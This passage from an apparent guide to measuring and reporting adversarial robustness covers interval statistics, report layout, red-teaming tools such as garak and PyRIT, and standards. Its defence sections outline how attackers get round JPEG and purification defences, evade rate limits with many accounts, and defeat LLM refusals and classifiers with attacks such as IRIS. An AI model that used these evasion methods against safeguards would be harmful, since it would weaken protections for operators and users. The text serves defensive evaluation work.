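Clustering also has large effects in ordinary tests of language models. Miller found that allowing for it tripled the standard error on a set of questions about shared passages of text. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that a model's score varied between samples of 100 maths problems with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score only 51% of the time.

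Resampling by template raised this to 85%, which is still too low. On a set of programming tasks, intervals from resampling by software project contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because a single project leaves nothing to resample. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Even then, intervals for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts were too narrow, so k-attempt rates need extra caution.

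An attacker who adapts makes attempts even more dependent on each other. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different expert or random seed.

The report also has to count successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

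### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

Suppose the marketplace has a new version of its classifier, and the tester attacks both versions afresh on the same 1,000 photographs:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 250 | 30 | 280 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 660 | 720 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy rose from 28.0% to 31.0%. The versions agree on 910 photographs, so only the other 90 are evidence of which is better. The new version did better on 60 of these and worse on 30. If the versions were equally vulnerable, these disagreements would split like coin tosses, usually close to 45 each way.

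McNemar's test measures how unusual the split is. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the versions were equally vulnerable, and a value of 10 or more only about 0.16% of the time. The tester can therefore be fairly sure that the new version is better against these attacks. The 95% interval for the improvement is:

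(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 3.0 ± 1.9 points

A tester who had only the two accuracies would have to treat them as results from separate samples. The interval would then be −1.0 to 7.0 points, which includes zero improvement. Comparing the versions photograph by photograph is more precise because the same photographs are usually difficult for both.

The formula for the statistic becomes unreliable with fewer than about 25 disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several alternatives and favours the mid-p version over the standard exact test, which is often too cautious. If 9 of 11 disagreements favour the new version, the exact test gives a probability of 6.5% for a split at least this uneven, in either direction. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split, leaving 3.9%.

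Making many comparisons also increases the risk of a false alarm. If testers compare the two versions separately in each of ten product categories and accept a 5% risk each time, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. They can use a stricter threshold for each category or decide beforehand which comparison matters.

### How many inputs a test needs

Before running the test, the tester should work out how small a change it could reliably detect. A common aim is an 80% chance of finding a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two versions tested on the same inputs, Miller's formula then simplifies to:

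n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect and d is the share of inputs on which the versions differ. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the two error limits. To detect a change of five points, such as a fall in the attack success rate from 70% to 65%, the tester needs roughly:

| Test | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Same inputs, versions differ on 10% | 310 |
| Same inputs, versions differ on 20% | 620 |
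| Same inputs, versions differ on 30% | 930 |
| Separate inputs for each version | 1,370 per version |

The marketplace's 900 photographs are therefore enough for a paired test unless the versions differ on nearly 30% of them. The tester can estimate d from a small trial run. If the inputs come in clusters, the tester should multiply these numbers by the design effect.

Detecting half the change takes roughly four times as many inputs. Improvements are also hard to detect when success rates are low, because even a large relative improvement is a small change in percentage points. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts for each model when the prompts are not paired. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a tester would miss such an improvement more than three-quarters of the time.

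More attempts per scenario are a poor substitute for more scenarios. In an example where the difficulty of questions is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Miller shows that asking each question twice instead of once lowers the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times lowers the variance by half. No number of repeats can lower it by more than two thirds.

### What no interval covers

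The marketplace's interval of 66.9% to 72.9% applies only to the attacks in the test. A stronger attack might exceed the upper end, and adding more photographs to the test would not rule that out.

The interval is also valid only if the test inputs resemble the ones the operator will face. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts resemble real attacks. But a test on one kind of input can't establish a limit on the success rate for another kind unless there is reason to think the two rates are similar.

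A larger sample also doesn't remove errors caused by the judge's mistakes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against running statistical tests directly on a language model's judgments, even when it agrees well with people. His software package, evalstats, uses a smaller set of at least 15 human labels to estimate the judge's bias, then corrects the rate and includes the extra uncertainty in the interval.

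### How often published results include intervals

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. Arawjo puts the share that report any statistics at 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers. These figures cover benchmarks in general, and there seems to be no comparable count for robustness tests or red-teaming.

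The closest evidence is Kaur's preliminary review of nine safety disclosures for leading AI models. Only one result in the disclosures included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the documents described how the trials depended on one another. According to Arawjo, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask for intervals in their proposed guidelines. Free software can calculate these intervals. Developers who don't publish them could at least publish the numbers of harmful outcomes, trials and scenarios, so that operators can calculate a Wilson interval and judge whether clustering makes it too narrow.

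## Laying out the report for an operator

The tester now has the counts for the marketplace's 1,000 photographs, a curve of success at every budget, the saved scores, a table of costs and an interval for each rate. Most operators will read about one page, so that page should contain the results that could change one of their four decisions: whether to deploy the system, where to restrict it, whether to buy a defence, and whether an update made things worse. Details needed only to check or repeat the test can go on later pages.

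### What belongs on the first page

| First page | Why the operator needs it | Detail behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model in one sentence | The rates apply only to this attacker | Full limits, attack software, versions and settings |
| Clean accuracy | A defence or update can lower it | Confusion matrix without an attack |
| Attack success rate with its interval | It measures how often the attacks work, and how precisely the tester knows this | The five counts, and every attack's result on every input |
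| Budget or number of attempts | A higher limit usually gives a higher rate | Success at every budget, queries per success |
| Confidence on fooled inputs | Reviewers who see only low-confidence answers miss the confident mistakes | All saved scores, calibration |
| Worst categories | These are the first uses to restrict | Rates and intervals for every category |
| Severity | A rare mistake can cause most of the harm | Table of costs |
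| What the tester did not test | Readers may otherwise take a gap for a good result | Reasons for each gap |

The threat model comes first because someone who reads "70.0%" without it will make their own assumptions about the attacker. The report needs only one rate for successful attacks. The same test also gives a fooling rate of 67.0% and a misclassification ratio of 72.0%, but an operator who sees all three may think they come from different tests. Anyone who needs the other two can calculate them from the counts.

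For an agent, the share of ordinary tasks it completes replaces clean accuracy, and the number of attempts per goal replaces the budget.

### A complete page for the marketplace

Suppose the main test used an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The first page could then look like this:

| Marketplace photograph classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated attacker | A seller who knows the model's weights and wants any wrong category |
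| Largest change allowed | 4 of the 255 brightness steps for each pixel value |
| Sample | 1,000 photographs drawn at random from sellers' uploads |
| Accuracy without an attack | 90.0% (900 of 1,000; interval 88.0% to 91.7%) |
| Attack success rate | 70.0% of the photographs the classifier first got right (630 of 900; interval 66.9% to 72.9%) |
| Accuracy under attack | 27.0% (270 of 1,000; interval 24.3% to 29.8%) |
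| Attacker who sees only the category | Fooled the classifier on 250 of 1,000 photographs, with up to 1,000 uploads for each; giving up after 300 uploads costs about €27 per success |
| Confidence when fooled | 0.90 or more on 410 of the 630; attacks that aim for high confidence reach this on 600 of 900 |
| Worst category | Medicines: 75.0% mislabelled under attack (150 of 200 extra photographs; interval 68.6% to 80.5%) |
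| Severity | Estimated cost of mistakes rises from €0.53 to €4.13 per photograph; medicines that pass as other goods cause 73% of the cost under attack |
| Not tested | Cropped photographs, stickers on the goods, larger changes, attacks built on a substitute model |
| Limits of the result | The intervals are at the 95% level and cover only these attacks; better ones could succeed more often |

Every percentage has its counts beside it, so the operator can recalculate the intervals. The operator can use this page alone to decide about deployment or restrictions. If the decision is about a defence or an update, the tester can add a second column with results from the same test on the other version.

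### Correcting "the model is 30% secure"

The 70.0% on this page is a rate per photograph, and a seller can try more than one. If a seller has five products whose photographs resemble random draws from the 900, the attacks would fool the classifier on at least one of them 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵). A manager who subtracts 70.0% from 100% and summarises the page as "the model is 30% secure" would make it sound as if the marketplace were safe from three attackers in ten.

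A correct line would be:

"A seller who knows the model's weights and changes each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 can make the classifier mislabel about 70% of the photographs it normally gets right (630 of 900; 95% interval 66.9% to 72.9%). Better attacks could succeed more often."

If there is room for only a few words, "attacks succeeded on 630 of 900 photographs" is still accurate.

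### What existing tools report

No tool in this comparison produces the whole page. Five of them test classifiers: HEART, AdvSecureNet, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*art.metrics*), MindSpore's MindArmour (*mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*), and H2O Model Security, which tests models for tabular data.

The other three are for testing language models. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) describes a score in the company's watsonx.governance product. *Reporting* comes from garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model sets of attack prompts, called probes, and judges the replies with programs called detectors. PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

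In the table, "none" means that the documentation of the tool's metrics describes no such output.

| Tool | Rate | Effort | Model confidence | Uncertainty | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEART | Accuracy before and under attack | Advises reporting results by perturbation size or queries | None | None | None |
| AdvSecureNet | Attack success rate, accuracy drop | Success rate divided by perturbation size | None | None | Includes adversarial training |
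| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Verified error for tree models | Average successful change, CLEVER | None | None | Includes defences, gives no advice |
| MindSpore | Misclassification rate | Average distance; takes query counts and times | In the wrong and true class | None | Measures a defence's effect |
| H2O Model Security | Accuracy before and after, share of predictions flipped | None | Loss instead | None | None |
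| IBM | Refusal score from 0 to 1 | Three levels of attack | None | None | General advice |
| garak | Success rate for each probe and detector | Success within k attempts | None | 95% interval | None |
| PyRIT | Share of objectives achieved | Turns and time | None | Accuracy of the judge | None |

Only garak gives an interval for the success rate. When there are at least 30 results, it calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results at random. If garak has figures for a detector's error rates, the interval accounts for them. Otherwise, the interval is calculated as if the detector made no errors. Like the normal interval, a plain bootstrap interval has zero width when no attack succeeds, so the tester should replace it with the upper bound for zero successes.

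Only IBM offers advice on defences, such as choosing a safety-trained model or adding filters. Its list is the same whatever the score, so it doesn't show the operator which measure would have stopped the attacks that worked.

IBM's tool compares each reply with a list of refusal phrases. A reply that dodges the request with a question counts against the model, which is why IBM calls the score a lower bound on robustness. But a keyword search can also overstate robustness, for example when a model apologises and then complies, so an operator should not treat the score as a guaranteed minimum.

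Microsoft's PyRIT returns its success rate as a whole percentage, so 3 successes in 1,000 attacks appear as 0%. It also allows an attack to end as "undetermined". If 6 of 100 attacks succeed, 74 fail and 20 are undetermined, the success rate is 6% of all attacks and 7.5% of those with a clear result. If all the undetermined attacks worked, the rate would be 26%. The tester should report the number of successful, failed and undetermined attacks.

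These results can lose information when another program imports them. DefectDojo, which collects security findings, grades every successful PyRIT attack as "high" severity because PyRIT has no severity field, so a refund to a stranger would get the same grade as a rude joke. DefectDojo also doesn't import failed attacks, so an operator can't calculate a success rate from its list.

Some layouts are worth copying. H2O Model Security shows how much an attack raises the model's loss for each value in a column, so an operator can see, for example, whether it harms predictions for men more than for women. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, prints a one-line result, a grid of attack goals by attack method, and a table with the worst attacks first. In its example, 4 of 6 attacks succeeded (66.7%). Printing the counts lets readers see how little evidence there is. Even if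 the six attacks were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 30% to 90%.

### One name, several quantities

"Adversarial accuracy" is the most confusing name among the classifier tools because they calculate it differently. For the marketplace it is 28.0% in AdvSecureNet, which counts all photographs, and 30.0% in HEART, which counts only those the classifier got right before the attack. The suggested way to measure damage in HEART is to subtract either its robust accuracy or its adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy. Subtracting adversarial accuracy mixes two denominators, because clean accuracy is a share of all photographs and HEART's adversarial accuracy is a share of those first classified correctly. If no attack worked, adversarial accuracy would be 100%, and the damage to a classifier with 90% clean accuracy would come out as −10 points.

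MindSpore judges defences using two MindArmour measures, "classification accuracy variance" and "attack success rate variance". "Variance" here evidently means the change after a defence is applied, because a higher accuracy "variance" is supposed to be better. It does not have its usual statistical meaning of how much a result varies between samples.

Tools for testing language models differ mainly in how they count repeated attempts. In the marketplace's agent test, 60 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, and those successes covered 12 of 100 goals. If each goal had one prompt, garak's ordinary success rate would be 6%. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* says its tool runs each prompt several times but counts repeated successes only once, so its rate would be 12%. In Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard*, the attack success rate is the number of findings graded from low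 to critical, divided by the number of attacks, so regrading one of those findings as informative lowers the rate.

garak can print both kinds of rate. Its documentation gives an example with five prompts and five replies to each, where the one-attempt rate is 20% and the five-attempt rate is 100%. An operator who receives only the first might think that the model usually holds out, although every prompt worked at least once.

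### Composite scores and colour grades

A composite score combines several results into one number. AdvSecureNet's "perturbation effectiveness", for example, is the attack success rate divided by the size of the change. An attack that succeeds on 20% of inputs with a change of 1/255 gets twice the score of one that succeeds on 80% with 8/255. If nobody at the marketplace would notice a change of 8/255, the second attack is more dangerous.

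MindArmour can draw several measures as a radar chart, with one axis per measure and a line joining the values into a shape. The shape is hard to interpret because high values mean a more successful attack on some axes and a less successful one on others. A successful attack produces a high misclassification rate but low confidence in the true class. In MindSpore's example, all five values drop from "before" to "after", so the second shape lies inside the first. The drop in confidence in the true class favours the attacker, even though the smaller shape looks like an improvement.

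garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes a more careful composite for language models:

1. Grade each combination of probe and detector from 1 (worst) to 5, once for the share of attacks the model resisted and once for how that share compares with other models.
2. Keep the lower grade.
3. Put the grades into two groups, Tier 1 for the most important probes and Tier 2 for the next. Leave out lower tiers.
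4. Take the harmonic mean of each group, which is the number of grades divided by the sum of 1/grade. This gives bad grades more influence than an ordinary average does.
5. Average the two means, with Tier 1 counting twice as much as Tier 2, and round to one decimal.

Suppose two chatbots get these grades:

| | Tier 1 grades | Tier 2 grades | Tier 1 mean | Tier 2 mean | Score with 2:1 weights | Score with equal weights |
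|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot P | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot Q | 3, 3 | 4, 3 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

P ranks above Q with garak's weights but below it with equal weights. The order changes when Tier 1 counts about 1.4 times as much as Tier 2. The operator can't determine the right weights from test results, because they depend on how harmful the failures in each tier would be in their own product.

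Averaging can also hide a severe failure. If a tier has 99 grades of 5 and one of 1, the harmonic mean is still 4.8. In its ordinary report, garak uses the lowest grade instead, which would be 1. That makes the failure visible, but a model that fails one probe gets the same grade as a model that fails all 100.

Grades and colours can also exaggerate small differences near a boundary. If two grades were divided at a pass rate of 70%, a model that resisted 69 of 100 attacks would get a lower grade than one that resisted 71. Their uncertainty intervals are 59.4% to 77.2% and 61.5% to 79.0%, so the test gives almost no reason to prefer the second model.

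Relative grades depend on the other models in the comparison. garak's *Calibration* describes the relative score as a Z-score, which is how many standard deviations a model's pass rate is above or below the other models' average. If the others resist 20% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that resists 40% gets an excellent Z-score of +2 even though 60% of attacks on it succeed. Keeping the lower of the two grades guards against this.

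The comparison group also changes, so an unchanged model can get a different score. garak's developers expect scores to fall as they release new versions of the tool. They provide a checksum that shows when two scores are not comparable. They also warn that relying on the score instead of the full results is a security risk "without exceptions".

They still publish the score because some people need one. If a company runs 200 chatbots and its security team needs 15 minutes to read the first page of each report, reading them all takes 50 hours, and the most vulnerable chatbot could be last. A composite score can put the reports in a sensible order, and it does little harm if some adjacent reports are in the wrong order. The team should choose the weights before seeing the results, use the same version and settings for every chatbot, and move any chatbot with a grade of 1 in Tier 1 to the front.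 Decisions to deploy a chatbot or buy a defence should be based on the first page rather than the score.

### What official texts ask for

In NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note that results from different papers are routinely not comparable because they rest on different assumptions and methods. They define risk to include both how far an attack threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, which is a good reason to put severity on the first page. The taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a rate, and it leaves the acceptable level of risk open because that depends on the use.

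They do recommend a way of presenting results. A tester should measure accuracy and robustness together and plot them against each other. Suppose three versions of the marketplace's classifier have these results:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90% | 27% |
| Version 2 | 85% | 40% |
| Version 3 | 84% | 35% |

The operator can reject version 3, because version 2 is better on both measures. The plot isn't enough to choose between the other two. If all mistakes are equally bad, version 2 is the better choice when attackers send more than about 28% of the uploads, because it then makes fewer mistakes.

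ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview without requirements. Its workflow starts with choosing the goals and metrics, so nobody can pick the most flattering rate after the test. Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023), covers attempts to prove robustness mathematically. An attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, and a report should list the inconclusive inputs separately.

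Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closest to naming a metric. The ISO/IEC (2025) draft allows several, including the drop in performance between normal and altered inputs and the percentage of test cases that fail. For both, the organisation must set and justify its own threshold before the test, and the system counts as robust if the result is below it. The draft restricts methods like CLEVER to comparisons between models. ISO/IEC lists the standard as under development, with voting on the draft closed.

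The choice between these metrics can decide which classifier passes. If the accuracy drop may be at most 40 points, the marketplace's classifier fails with a drop of 63.0 points, while the earlier one, with a clean accuracy of only 60%, counts as robust with a drop of 33.0 points. Yet both are equally accurate under attack. An operator who sets a threshold for the drop should therefore also set a minimum for robust accuracy.

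A measured rate can also fall below the threshold by chance. If 4 of 100 attacks succeed and the threshold is 5%, the system passes, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. A cautious operator would require the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold.

The EU's AI Act is law, but it is no more specific. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover the level of robustness that the provider has tested, but neither article names a metric for robustness. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and it requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".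 The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

A provider could therefore declare a clean accuracy of 90.0% and describe robustness with whichever rate looks best. But Recital 74, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, urges providers to give operators this information clearly and without misleading statements (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*). A claim such as "The model is 30% secure" would be hard to defend under that standard.

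These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Sorting sellers' photographs isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the marketplace probably has no duty to publish these figures.

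## Choosing which defences to recommend

The marketplace's classifier could have an attack success rate of 70.0% for several reasons. Tiny changes may be enough to push most photographs into another category. The classifier may perform badly under any disturbance, including a poor camera. Or sellers may succeed mainly because they can try a thousand versions of the same picture without being stopped. Each cause needs a different defence, so a testing tool needs more than the success rate to recommend a useful one.

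### From a pattern to a defence

Most of the extra evidence comes from measurements the tester has already made, such as the noise rate, the curve of success against budget and the number of queries. The table also lists a check to make first, because some of these patterns can result from the way the attack works.

| Pattern in the results | Check first | Defence to consider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
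| Random noise changes almost as many labels as the attack | Whether the attack works properly | More varied training data | Collecting and labelling the data |
| Attacks succeed with small budgets, but noise doesn't | Which changes real attackers would make | Adversarial training | Lower clean accuracy, slower training |
| The operator needs proof that small changes can't alter a label | Whether attackers' changes fit within a provable radius | Randomised smoothing | Thousands of passes through the model per input |
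| Fooled images return to the right label after blurring or compression | An attack that allows for the blurring or compression | Input transformation, only as an extra layer | Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Attacks succeed only after many queries | Attacks built on a substitute model | Rate limits and monitoring | Delays for busy honest users |
| Most wrong answers have low confidence | Attacks that aim for high confidence | Confidence threshold | Manual checks |
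| A language model complies with forbidden requests | Whether the requests really break a rule | Refusal training, input and output classifiers | Refusals of honest requests |
| An agent does harm through its tools or data | Which permission each successful attack used | Narrower permissions, human approval | Staff time |

Several rows can apply to one system. The marketplace's classifier fits the second row, because white-box attacks succeed at 4/255, and also the fifth, because sellers who see only the category need hundreds of uploads.

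### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images at each step, and the network learns the correct labels for the altered versions. The developer looks for the weights θ that solve this problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the budget ε, that raises the loss on image x the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the resulting loss as small as possible on average. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2 before any change and 3.0 after the worst allowed change. Adversarial training would adjust the weights a lot for this image, whereas ordinary training would barely change them. In practice, projected gradient descent does the inner search, so the network trains against the worst change found, which may not be the worst possible.

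RobustBench lists 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. These entries show how far the method has come:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as are in CIFAR-10's training set, and few operators could match that. Results are also worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

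In the first and last rows of the table, the defended network's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the undefended network's, but the defended network is also much larger, which can hide some of the loss from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget, 3.5 points under an L2 budget of 0.5, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches were approximate. With exact matches alone, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points, based on ten networks, and the other averages changed by half a point or less.

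If all mistakes are equally bad, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes when the attackers' share of inputs is above this level:

break-even share = loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + gain in robust accuracy)

For the best defended CIFAR-10 network, the break-even share is 1.1 / (1.1 + 73.7) = 1.5% compared with RobustBench's undefended network. The best undefended network in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Compared with that network, the break-even share is 5.8 / (5.8 + 73.7) = 7.3% if attacks fool the undefended network every time. The recommendation can therefore depend on which undefended model the operator would otherwise use.

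Training also takes roughly 11 times as long with a ten-step attack, which adds about ten forward and backward passes to each training step. Training for too long can make the model less robust, a problem called robust overfitting. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a small network's robust accuracy on test images rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell as training continued. Developers should therefore measure robust accuracy on separate images throughout training and keep the version that scores highest.

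### When the operator needs a guarantee

Adversarial training lowers the success rate of known attacks but doesn't prove that better ones will fail. An operator who needs proof can use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 74% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, which is good evidence that the method works for small changes to the input.

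The radius may still be too small for the operator's threat model. If an attacker changes each of a photograph's 150,000 pixel values by 4/255, the L2 size of the change is about 6.1. A radius of 0.5 covers a change to every value only if each moves by less than a third of a brightness step. Smoothing would therefore give the marketplace no guarantee against the attacks in its main test.

The method is also slow, because certifying each image takes 10,100 passes. If one pass takes a hundredth of a second, an image takes 101 seconds. An operator could certify only the inputs where a mistake would be most serious, such as photographs that the marketplace labels as ordinary goods but that come from sellers who also sell medicines.

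Some developers instead train networks whose answers a program can check mathematically. RobustBench lists one with a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the undefended network.

### Blurring and compressing inputs

Blurring, JPEG compression and added noise can destroy a carefully calculated pattern of small changes while leaving the picture recognisable. To test compression, the tester compresses the 630 photographs that fooled the marketplace's classifier and runs the classifier on them again. If it now labels 480 of them correctly, compression appears to lower the attack success rate from 70.0% to 150 / 900 = 16.7%.

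That figure may depend more on the attack than on the defence. An attack such as DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so almost any disturbance can change the label back. The tester should repeat the check with attacks that use their whole budget.

Attackers can also allow for the compression. JPEG rounds numbers, which leaves a gradient-based attack without a useful gradient. Attackers commonly solve this by compressing the image normally when calculating the model's answer, but treating the compression as if it changed nothing when calculating the gradient. If the defence changes images at random, they can average the gradient over many random versions. *Input threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, points out that attacks that need only the label avoid the gradient problem.

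More elaborate transformations have also failed. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise along with any adversarial changes. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that this protection collapses when the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and samples the defence's randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned versions did not prevent this.

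RobustBench has similar evidence on add-ons that change a trained network's internal processing instead of the image. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's activity, and the Neural ODE method adds an extra block to the network. The table compares each network's robust accuracy before and after the addition:

| Add-on | Without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best-known attack |
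|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each add-on appeared to help against the standard attacks, but the improvement disappeared against stronger ones. For the Neural ODE network, the stronger attacks included some built on the original network, which any attacker with a copy could still use.

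Transforming every input also lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. OWASP suggests running the model on both the original and the transformed input, and using the transformed one only if the answers differ strongly. That preserves most of the accuracy but at least doubles the number of model passes, and an attacker can look for changes that fool the model on both versions. A tool should base any recommendation of input transformation on results from an attack that knows about the transformation, not just on evidence that the model classifies fooled images correctly once they are transformed.

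### Rate limits and monitoring

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can make in a given time. It slows down attackers who have to find a successful input by trial and error, but it doesn't make the model more robust. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query a minute, that attack takes about 167 hours, which gives the operator time to notice it.

This estimate depends heavily on the attack. OWASP says attacks without knowledge of the model need thousands of queries, but NIST says recent ones need fewer than 1,000, which would take less than 17 hours. Adversarial patches (visible changes to a small area, such as a sticker) may need only tens of queries. An attack built on a substitute model needs no queries to the target during its search, so a rate limit doesn't slow the search.

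Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. The query attack on the marketplace needs 1,350 uploads per success if the seller gives up on difficult photographs after 300 uploads. With ten accounts each uploading 50 times a day, a success takes 2.7 days. Lowering the limit to 10 uploads a day per account increases this to 13.5 days, unless the seller opens another 40 accounts. The lower limit would also delay honest sellers with large catalogues.

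Monitoring can be more selective because it looks for the pattern an attack leaves. A query attack produces a long series of almost identical images, which few honest sellers would upload. OWASP advises comparing all the inputs in a period, not just consecutive ones, because an attacker can mix in unrelated images. The operator still needs to link accounts that belong to the same person.

OWASP also recommends hiding or rounding confidence scores. This gives score-based attacks less information, but OWASP warns that it resembles gradient masking and is fragile on its own. Sellers on the marketplace already see only the category.

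### Refusal training and classifiers for language models

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline forbidden requests. The developer pairs such requests with refusals and adjusts the weights to make the refusals more likely. Too much of this training can make the model refuse harmless requests. An operator who uses a model through a public service usually can't retrain it, so recommending refusal training to them amounts to recommending another model. Gray Swan's tracker can help them choose one, although it doesn't show how much of the difference between models comes from refusal training.

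Attackers can also target the internal signal associated with refusing. According to Talluri's literature review, one such attack, IRIS, succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 76% on GPT-4o. Another attack raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%. Developers have replaced these models, so the figures are poor estimates of today's rates, but they show that a model that resists most ordinary attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at its defence.

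Input and output classifiers are separate models that block suspicious prompts or replies, so an operator can add them without retraining the main model. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5 helped considerably in its coding and browser tests, but those results cover all the safeguards together and don't measure what a classifier would achieve alone. Classifiers also need testing with adaptive attacks, which beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined.

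A classifier with a low error rate can still block many honest messages if attacks are rare. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of attacks and 1% of honest emails, and 100 of the marketplace's next 100,000 emails are attacks. It blocks 90 attacks and 999 honest emails, or about 11 honest emails for each attack it blocks. The tester should therefore measure the classifier on ordinary messages as well as on attacks.

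### Limits on what an agent can do

OWASP published the third version of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications in August 2026, and prompt injection came first again. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. This boundary separates the instructions a model should follow from the content it should only read.

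OWASP's main reason, which NIST also gives, is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Databases avoid this problem with parameterised queries, which send a command and a customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP says language models have no clean equivalent. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, concludes that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero".

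Few prompt injection incidents have been recorded, and Coker reports that prompt injection wouldn't make OWASP's top ten if the risks were ranked by incident counts. OWASP argues that the counts understate the risk because companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. This may be right, but the counts would also be low if few attackers had tried. The measured success rates of adaptive attacks support the advice better than OWASP's explanation of the low counts does.

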